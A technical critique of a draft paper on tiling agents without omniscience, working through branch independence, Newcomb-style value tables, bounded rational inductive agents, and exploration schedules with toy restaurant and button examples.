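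Learning can't rescue Action Coordination in the same way. This is the assumption that the later action that looks best by itself belongs to the best pair, and an agent with perfectly accurate values can still violate it. Lemma 4 tries to guarantee it from the shape of the value table. It assumes that

- some action a* at o is at least as good as every other action there, whatever the agent does at ō, and strictly better in a case that the agent thinks possible,
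- the agent's choices satisfy branch independence,
- the action that looks best at o isn't a self-modifying one.

The proof has four steps.

1. The value of an action at o is the average of its row in the table, weighted by the probabilities of the actions at ō. By branch independence, every row has the same weights. The row for a* is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere that counts, so it has the highest average.
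2. The agent therefore chooses a*.
3. The agent's policy contains no randomness, so a* has probability 1. By branch independence, it still has probability 1 given any action a′ at ō, which makes the value of a′ equal to w(a*, a′).
4. Since a* is the best action in every column, w(a*, a′) is also the highest number in the column for a′. Ranking the actions at ō by their own values and ranking them by the best pair they belong to therefore give the same result.

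The argument is valid, and step 1 needs branch independence, as the draft shows with a counterexample. The row for a* is (0.9, 0.2) and the row for the other action is (0.8, 0.1). If the first column has probability q in both rows, the actions are worth 0.2 + 0.7q and 0.1 + 0.7q, so a* is ahead by 0.1 for every q. But if the agent believes that choosing a* goes with the second column and choosing the other action goes with the first, then a* is worth 0.2 and the other action 0.8, even though a* is better in each column.

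This is the structure of Newcomb's problem. If utility is 0.1 plus a thousandth of the money received, the table is exactly the one for a small box with $100 and a large box that holds $700 or nothing:

| Action at o | First column, or large box full | Second column, or large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| a*, or take both boxes | 0.9 ($800) | 0.2 ($100) |
| The other action, or leave the small box | 0.8 ($700) | 0.1 ($0) |

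Inferring that an option is better because it is better in every column is safe only if the columns don't depend on the choice. The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that evidential decision theory requires the columns to be probabilistically independent of the act, while causal decision theory requires them to be causally independent of it. Branch independence is a form of probabilistic independence. If an agent's beliefs satisfy it, an evidential agent can accept Lemma 4. But imposing it on an agent that believes its choices are correlated makes that agent value its options as a causal agent would in Newcomb's problem, with the contents of the large box held fixed.

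The comparison is limited because the agent, rather than a predictor, picks the column in the draft's table. It does so at ō, and the first column is better for it in both rows, so it is unclear why choosing a* would go with choosing the second. If the agent is certain of its rule, it is certain that it takes whichever action at ō has the higher value. With the draft's correlation, the first column is worth 0.8 and the second 0.2, so the agent is certain that it chooses the first. This is consistent with the correlation only if a* has probability zero.

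For an agent that knows its rule, the counterexample therefore depends on a belief about an action the agent doesn't take. The agent settles for 0.8 because it thinks a* would be accompanied by a mistake at ō, and since it never takes a*, it never tests that belief. This resembles the agent that took the $5 note after proving that the $10 note would bring nothing. Branch independence removes the error here because the agent then evaluates a* together with the first column, which gives 0.9, and so takes a*.

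Action Coordination also still holds in the example, because the first column contains the best pair and even the agent that settles for 0.8 chooses that column at ō. With a third column, it can fail. Suppose the rows are (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) for a* and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1) for the other action. The agent is certain that it takes the other action and the middle column, for 0.7, and believes that a* would go with the last column, for 0.2, so it has no reason to change its action at o. With that action fixed, the middle column looks best at ō, but the best pair, worth 0.9, is in the first column.

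### What independence rules out

In the game of red and green buttons, the agent needs correlation between choices to get the better outcome. Suppose it assigns an 80% chance to red at the other press. Under branch independence, that probability is the same whichever button it presses now, so it presses red, which has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4, compared with 0.2 × $10 = $2 for green.

The same 80% could instead come from an agent that assigns probability 0.8 to its program pressing red both times and 0.2 to its pressing green both times. Its beliefs about each press on its own are the same as before. But pressing green now means that the other press is green too, so green is worth $10 and red $5.

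| Belief | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of red at each press, independently | $4 | $2 |
| 80% chance of red at both, 20% of green at both | $5 | $10 |

Perfect correlation isn't necessary. With an 80% overall chance of red at each press, the agent prefers green as soon as pressing it raises the chance of green at the other press from 20% to more than 3/7, or about 43%. (At that point both buttons are worth about $4.29.)

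Branch independence excludes all such beliefs, even though an agent that is unsure what its own program does will usually think that its choices have something in common. This belief is also UDT 1.0's main way of coordinating with itself, because it chooses one policy point at a time. For an agent that is certain of two reds, branch independence gives green a value of $0, as separate trembles and separate nodes in a causal graph did.

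Branch independence can hold in problems with predictors, and an agent that satisfies it can still have good reason not to update. In counterfactual mugging the agent makes only one choice, so the condition holds trivially, and paying is still worth $45. In Transparent Newcomb, the prior that gave all four policies the same probability satisfies the condition, and leaving the small box was the better choice under that prior.

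The button example also shows that the draft's conclusion goes too far in claiming that the work completely solves the problem of weakening omniscience if the environment satisfies branch independence. The agent with independent 80% beliefs satisfies this condition, but it would still force itself to press green both times if it could, because that is worth $10 and its best ordinary action is worth only $4. Lemma 4 also requires an action that is best whatever happens at the other observation, and neither button qualifies. The theorem that uses the lemma lists this requirement, so the error is in the draft's summary of its results. Calling branch independence a fact about the environment is also odd, because it concerns how the agent's own choices relate to each other.

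### Full branch independence

In an appendix, the draft compares Lemma 4's assumptions with a much stronger condition, *full branch independence*. This combines the independence of choices with two further requirements. The first is that values in one branch don't change with the agent's choice in another, which echoes the condition on utilities in Demski and colleagues' split. (The draft refers to its companion for the details.) The second is that the value table be additive:

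w(a, a′) = C + f(a) + g(a′)

where C is a constant and a single ordinary action has the highest f. An additive table is easy to recognize, because switching from one row to another changes the value by the same amount in every column. The umbrella example has one:

| | Carry if clear | Leave if clear |
|---|---|---|
| Carry if cloudy | 8 | 8.6 |
| Leave if cloudy | 6 | 6.6 |

Carrying the umbrella on cloudy mornings is worth 2 more in either column. If the choices are also independent, the agent can pick the best row without any beliefs about the column, and coordination problems never arise. The button game isn't additive, because switching this press from red to green gains $10 if the other press is green but loses $5 if it is red.

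Additivity doesn't guarantee the other two requirements. The table in Lemma 4's counterexample is additive, since a* is better by 0.1 in both columns, but correlation between the choices still reversed the ranking. Version B of the biased-coin mugging is also additive, because each sequence after which the agent pays adds its own share to the chance of a prize. But paying after one sequence changes the agent's prospects after all the others, so the agent shouldn't act as if it had updated.

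The appendix claims that full branch independence implies the assumptions of Lemma 4, apart from the one about self-modification, but that those assumptions don't imply full branch independence. The first claim is right because, if the table is additive, the action with the highest f is best in every column, as the lemma requires.

The example offered for the second half doesn't work. It has to satisfy Lemma 4's assumptions and violate full branch independence. The draft calculates the values of two actions as

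0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.83

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.66

The weights are 0.3 and 0.7 in one row and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, so the choices aren't independent and the example violates an assumption of the lemma. The draft acknowledges that the choices are correlated, but not that this defeats the example's purpose. It also says the table isn't additive. If the entries follow the order in the calculation, the rows are (0.9, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.6). The first row is then better by 0.2 in both columns, so the table is additive. Reversing the second row would make the gaps 0.3 and 0.1, and the table would not be additive, but the weights would still differ.

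The claim is true, and a slightly different example proves it. If the rows are (0.9, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3) and the choices are independent, the first action is better by 0.2 in one column and 0.5 in the other, so the lemma applies even though the table isn't additive.

In the draft's example, the agent prefers the first action despite the correlation, and would do so under any correlation, because that action's lowest entry, 0.8, is higher than the other action's highest, 0.7. In the Newcomb-like table, the rows overlap because the dominant action can bring as little as 0.2 and the other as much as 0.8. Correlation can make the dominant action the worse choice only when the rows overlap like this, so an agent whose table has no overlap can rank its actions without assuming that its choices are independent.

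## Conditions weaker than branch independence

Branch independence determines what an agent should believe about its other choices when it considers an action it won't take, and that belief can be wrong. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* also tries two ways of doing without branch independence. The first requires the agent's action to be the best reply to anything it might do at the other observation. The second has the agent try every combination of actions. In both, the agent learns what its choices are worth, whereas the theorem of Demski and colleagues requires it to know this already.

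### An error that doesn't grow

In the restaurant example, J was the noon menu in the best pair of order and menu. Faith in Joint Argmax requires the program to expect at least the highest value in its table when it supposes that it prints J. The draft lets this expectation fall short by an amount ε:

max over a of E(u | π∗(o) = a and π∗(ō) = J) ≥ max over a and a′ of w(a, a′) − ε

A self-modifying action can then be worth at most ε more than the best ordinary one. The bound is ε because the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once and no other step multiplies the error. The bound can't be improved, because the program that expected 8 instead of 9 from ordering fish had an ε of 1 and gained exactly 1 by forcing the stew menu. If self-modifying actions can affect several other observations, ε must be the largest shortfall among them.

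The program can also be wrong about whether the menu that looks best at noon is J, or about whether it follows its rule. The original proof relies on certainty about both when it replaces one condition with another. Let C and C′ be the two conditions, and let G be an event that makes them equivalent. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, then

E(u | C) ≤ E(u | C′) + P(not G | C) + P(not G | C′)

If G has probability 0.99 under each condition, replacing C with C′ adds at most 0.02 to the error. The proof has two such replacements, so the total error would be at most ε + 0.04.

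This inequality is correct, but its probabilities are conditional on what the agent does, and P(not G | C) can be as high as P(not G)/P(C). Suppose "not G" has probability 0.001. The error is at most 0.002 if C has probability 1/2, but it could be 1 if C also has probability 0.001. The draft's Lemma 2, which says that these errors average out to zero, therefore applies only to conditions that keep a positive probability in the limit. An agent that settles on a policy ends up giving most of its actions probability zero. The proof needs the bound for whichever order looks best supposing that J follows, but the agent might settle on a different one.

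### Agents that test promises

For the learning, the draft relies on *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), a conference paper with full proofs. The paper's agent faces a series of decision problems. In each round it picks an option, estimates its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for the options the agent does not pick.

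The agent considers a set of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A *bounded rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, satisfies two requirements:

- Its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has tested it by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis has failed. Its record, the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests, must fall without limit over the rounds in which it promises more.

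Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises 0.5 is always accurate, so the agent can estimate less than 0.5 only finitely often. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, its average reward must be at least 0.5.

The same reasoning works in a problem where an agent that knew every consequence of its own program couldn't choose consistently. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option such an agent expected to choose, the other would be better. A BRIA gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first almost always, without having to value the reward of 1 that it can never get. In Newcomb's problem it learns to leave the small box, because a hypothesis that predicts the large prize for doing so is correct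 every time.

Promises are needed because simply comparing past rewards can mislead. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent receives the number it picks. One policy always takes the largest number, and another takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one. If the agent happens to test the first policy mostly on days when every number is low, the second will seem better. A promise can allow for how good the day's options are.

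Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is lower. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance each round. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited amount over time, so it can always eventually afford another test.

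Suppose the restaurant has changed its recipes, and the pairs are now worth these amounts on a scale from 0 to 1:

| w(a, a′) | Print stew | Print salad |
|---|---|---|
| Order fish | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Order vegetables | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A hypothesis with a wealth of 1 promises 1 for vegetables and stew, wins the auction and pays 1. The program follows it and earns 0.2, which is all the hypothesis has left. Another hypothesis, which promises 0.9 for fish and stew, now wins. It pays 0.9 and gets 0.9 back, so it can keep winning. The paper suggests one possible allowance, which gives the ith hypothesis 1/(n × i²) in round n. If the failed hypothesis is third on the list, it can't outbid 0.9 again until the round number is about 545 times what it was when the hypothesis failed.

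The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it has to cover. If it had only as much time as they do, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different one, promise a reward of 1, and never be tested. The auction needs more time than the hypotheses by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes.

### What the learning result establishes

The draft applies this theory by treating each pair of actions as an option. For every pair, it includes hypotheses that promise slightly less than the pair is worth. In the new restaurant, a hypothesis that recommends fish and stew and promises 0.9 − δ beats its promise by δ on average. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually stay at or above 0.9 − δ, however small δ is, and so it must earn 0.9 on average. If c_t is the pair it takes in round t and v is the highest value in the table, then

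(1/T) × Σ (v − w(c_t)) → 0

The proof is valid if the rewards for each pair average out to that pair's value in the table. It follows a theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues about options with unpredictable payoffs. Their theorem requires the payoffs to be unpredictable to the agent itself, which has more computing time than its hypotheses, but the draft gives the agent and its hypotheses the same time limit. A shared limit can work for a short list of simple hypotheses, but not for an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within the limit.

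The learner in this theorem chooses an order and a menu together, much as UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy. Separate learners might not coordinate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs playing a game against each other can settle arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with one fixed action, so they can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if each press in the game of red and green buttons had its own learner, neither could guarantee itself more than $0, so the two could also settle close to pressing red every time, for $5, and still satisfy the definition of a BRIA.

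Requiring only that an average go to zero would also allow a strict preference for self-modification in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, whereas Demski and colleagues exclude any such preference. If the modification lasts, one of these rounds is enough to change the agent in every later round.

Finally, the theorem limits the agent's losses, but Faith in Joint Argmax is a condition on its expectations. A program could order fish and print stew every day, losing nothing, and still expect only 0.84 from ordering fish because it gave stew a probability of 0.8. For Faith in Joint Argmax to hold, the program's beliefs must also improve as it learns.

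### Calibrated prices and estimates that track rewards

The draft places two requirements on beliefs, which together it calls the Minimal Condition for Rationality.

The first weaker condition is that conditional prices be calibrated. Over all the rounds in which some condition C is true, the average price of an event given C must match how often the event happens. This must also hold for any infinite selection of those rounds that a fast program can pick out. For example, if the price of stew given fish is 0.7, stew must follow about 70% of fish orders, on weekends as well as weekdays.

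A trader can exploit a violation by staking a fixed fraction of its money each time. Suppose an event happens 10 percentage points more often than its price implies, and the trader stakes 5% of its money on each bet. By the draft's calculation, the logarithm of its wealth grows by at least 0.05 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.0025 per bet on average. At that rate, 10,000 bets multiply its money by at least 72 billion. This argument is sound, and a logical inductor is designed to prevent such profits.

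The second requirement is that the agent's estimates track its rewards. In the rounds when the agent takes a particular pair, the rewards must average to the pair's true value, again on every infinite selection of rounds that a fast program can pick out.

Calibration and tracking can correct a settled agent's beliefs about what it does, but they don't constrain its off-policy values, because an action it never takes settles no bets and brings no rewards.

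The draft also argues that both requirements are necessary for its tiling result, given its other assumptions. The argument about tracking doesn't show this, because it assumes that any failure affects a substantial share of rounds. Suppose the program orders vegetables and prints stew only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and earns 0.1 each time although the pair's true value is 0.2. Tracking fails, but the program loses almost nothing on average. An estimate that is too low also gives the program no reason to force itself into that pair.

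An agent reasoning about its own rule needs beliefs about its own beliefs, and another part of the draft concerns this difficulty. Every quantity in the draft's bound is one of the agent's own prices, so the agent can decide whether to modify itself by comparing prices, without a further opinion about whether those prices are right. However, the proof assumes that the later self acts on the prices of the same round, and the draft leaves open what happens if the later self has prices of its own. The proof therefore excludes one of the main reasons for trusting one's later self, that it will have thought for longer.

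### Domination at the chosen action

The first way to avoid branch independence is a condition the draft calls realized cross-block domination. Let a_o be the action the agent takes at o. The condition is

w(a_o, a′) = max over a of w(a, a′), for every action a′ at ō

where a ranges over the ordinary actions at o. In the new restaurant, a program that orders fish satisfies this condition. Fish is the better order with stew, by 0.9 to 0.2, and with salad, by 0.6 to 0.5.

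Lemma 4 used branch independence to show that an agent would choose an action that is best in every column. This condition assumes that the agent would choose such an action. It allows the agent's choices to be correlated, but the table must still have an action that is best in every column, and neither the original restaurant nor the button game has one.

The draft's guarantee covers only pairs of observations that meet the condition and whose best-looking action at o is an ordinary one. The agent can look for the best result among those pairs, but a better one may exist outside them. The draft therefore calls this approach bounded optimality, in contrast to finding the global optimum.

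### The gap in Lemma 7

Lemma 7 is supposed to show that domination is enough for Action Coordination, so that the noon action that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair. The proof goes as follows.

1. By domination, the highest value in the column for a′ is w(a_o, a′).
2. The agent's policy is deterministic, so it takes a_o with probability 1. For any a′ with positive probability, the conditional value of a′ is therefore w(a_o, a′).
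3. The highest value in each column thus equals the conditional value of that column's action, for every a′. Ranking the actions by either number gives the same result.

Step 3 doesn't follow. Step 2 covers only actions of positive probability, and a deterministic policy has just one of those at ō.

The new restaurant provides a counterexample. Suppose the program is certain that it orders fish and prints salad, for 0.6. Printing stew has probability zero, so its conditional value could be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. If the program believes that stew would go with vegetables, stew is worth 0.2 and salad looks better. Yet the best pair is fish and stew. Domination holds, since the program orders fish, and fish looks like the better order whatever it believes about the menu, because fish never brings less than 0.6 and vegetables never more than 0.5. (The lemma also requires that no self-modifying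 action look better than fish. This is true if, for example, the only one available is to order vegetables and force the salad menu, which is worth 0.5.)

The draft correctly points out that the proof never uses the agent's beliefs about ō given an untaken action at o, since those would be off-policy. But step 3 relies on beliefs in the other direction, about what the agent does at o given an untaken action at ō.

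The missing assumption is that the agent would still take a_o whichever action it took at ō:

P(a_o at o | a′ at ō) = 1

This is one direction of branch independence, and Lemma 4 relies on it for the same step. Assuming it for J, the noon action in the best pair, is enough. No menu's conditional value can exceed the highest number in its column, and under this assumption the value of J equals the highest number in the whole table. In the restaurant, stew is then worth 0.9 and salad at most 0.6, so the program prints stew.

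With this repair, a program that follows its rule at both observations gets the best pair in the table. Any better outcome it misses must come from pairs of observations the condition doesn't cover. The program could also learn the value of stew by occasionally printing it while still ordering fish.

According to the draft, the agent can verify domination from its own beliefs. But this requires comparing all four values in the table, and a program that always orders fish and prints salad observes only the 0.6. Tracking doesn't ensure that the program is right about the other three.

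A more serious problem is the assumption that the action with the highest true conditional value at o isn't self-modifying. That is almost exactly what a tiling theorem is meant to prove. If the agent's estimates also approach the true values, as the draft's proof requires, the conclusion follows immediately, with or without domination. The restaurant example shows how much this assumption excludes. If the program that prints salad could order fish and force the stew menu, doing so would be worth 0.9, while its best ordinary order is worth 0.6. The theorem wouldn't apply to this program because self-modification would have the highest value.

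### Trying every pair of actions

In the second way, the agent commits to exploring. The draft calls this a GLIE commitment, from reinforcement learning's "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The agent must take every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but the share of rounds in which it explores must shrink to zero. A fast program must be able to compute the exploration schedule.

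For instance, the restaurant program could explore in every round whose number is a perfect square, going through the four pairs in turn. Once it has learned that fish and stew is the best pair, an exploratory round yields 0.35 less on average than choosing that pair, because the four pairs have a mean value of 0.55.

| Rounds | Exploratory rounds | Trials of each pair | Share of rounds | Average cost per round |
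|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 25 | 1% | 0.0035 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 0.1% | 0.00035 |

The table gives each round the cost the program would have if it knew the best pair from the start. The total cost keeps growing, here from 35 to 350, although the average goes to zero.

This approach keeps the two requirements on beliefs and the original assumptions about fairness and limited self-modification. The proof also assumes that the decision recurs forever, that the rewards for each pair vary unpredictably around a constant mean, and that the agent learns from them as a BRIA does. It doesn't assume branch independence, a dominant action, or a single best pair.

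The program can now order vegetables, print stew and observe the result, so it no longer has to infer that result from its beliefs about what it would do. It can also learn the value of self-modification without modifying itself. By Fine-Grained Fairness, ordering fish and forcing stew has the same value as ordering fish and printing stew, so the program can do the latter and observe the result.

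Every self-modifying action has the value of some pair in the table, so none is worth more than v. The advantage of self-modifying in any round is therefore at most v − w(c_t), the amount by which the agent's own pair falls short of the best. For a learner that chooses pairs, this shortfall averages out to zero. In the restaurant, the program learns to order fish and print stew for a value of 0.9, and it gains nothing by forcing itself to do so.

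An earlier forum post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, warns that its tiling argument fails if the agent takes exploration steps, because the argument requires the agent always to take the highest-value action and an exploring agent sometimes doesn't. The draft avoids this problem by proving a result only about averages, so rare exceptions don't matter.

However, the result doesn't carry over to an agent that uses UDT 1.0 to choose one action at a time. Suppose such a program usually orders fish and prints salad. After 10,000 rounds on the schedule above, it has printed stew 50 times, 25 with fish and 25 with vegetables. Given those frequencies, the conditional value of stew is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, while the value of salad is just under 0.6. The program has measured all four pairs accurately and still prints salad. It also still has a reason to force the stew menu, which would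 raise its earnings from 0.6 to 0.9.

The learner would prefer stew to salad if more than about 4/7 of its trials of stew were with fish. The preferences of a learner that compares pairs don't depend on these proportions. But such a learner never has to trust a later choice, so it is open to the objection that Demski and colleagues raised against their own theorem for UDT 1.1.

A one-step agent can't explore, because it makes its two choices only once. It observes one number in the table and has no later round in which to use it. An agent also can't repeatedly try a pair of choices that destroys it. The draft suggests that similar commitments may exist for one-step agents but doesn't describe any.

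### Whether explored values hold for deliberate choices

Even with endless repetition, an action may bring one reward when the agent tries it occasionally and another when the agent takes it routinely. The draft's assumption about constant rewards rules this out because it applies to any selection of rounds that a fast program can pick out, such as the perfect squares. Fish and stew must therefore bring 0.9 on average both in scheduled trials and in ordinary rounds.

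Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem where this can fail. If the agent chooses option A with probability p, then A is worth 1/4 + p/2, and option B is worth p/4 more than A.

| Probability of choosing A | Value of A | Value of B | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.2575 | about 0.257 |
| 0.99 | 0.745 | 0.9925 | about 0.747 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

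An agent that usually takes B and tries A at random once in a hundred rounds finds that A is slightly worse. It has measured both values correctly, but it would earn almost three times as much by always taking A. Oesterheld and colleagues use this example to argue against judging agents by regret, the difference between the best option's value and what the agent earns. Regret here is p²/4, where p is the probability of taking A, so an agent that never takes A has the lowest regret but also earns the least.

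As in the earlier Newcomb example, a predictable schedule helps if the predictor foresees the choice in each round. A scheduled trial of A then gives a reward of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for a round of B, so the agent learns to take A. But if the predictor sets p according to the agent's general habits, a rare trial of A gives only about 0.25, even though always taking A would give 0.75. The mean reward for A then isn't constant, so the draft's theorem doesn't apply.

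This can happen without a predictor. Suppose fish stew brings 0.9 once regular customers know they can get it every day, but only 0.5 when it appears unannounced. A program that prints the stew menu only for isolated trials will measure 0.5, compare it with 0.6 for salad, and keep serving salad.
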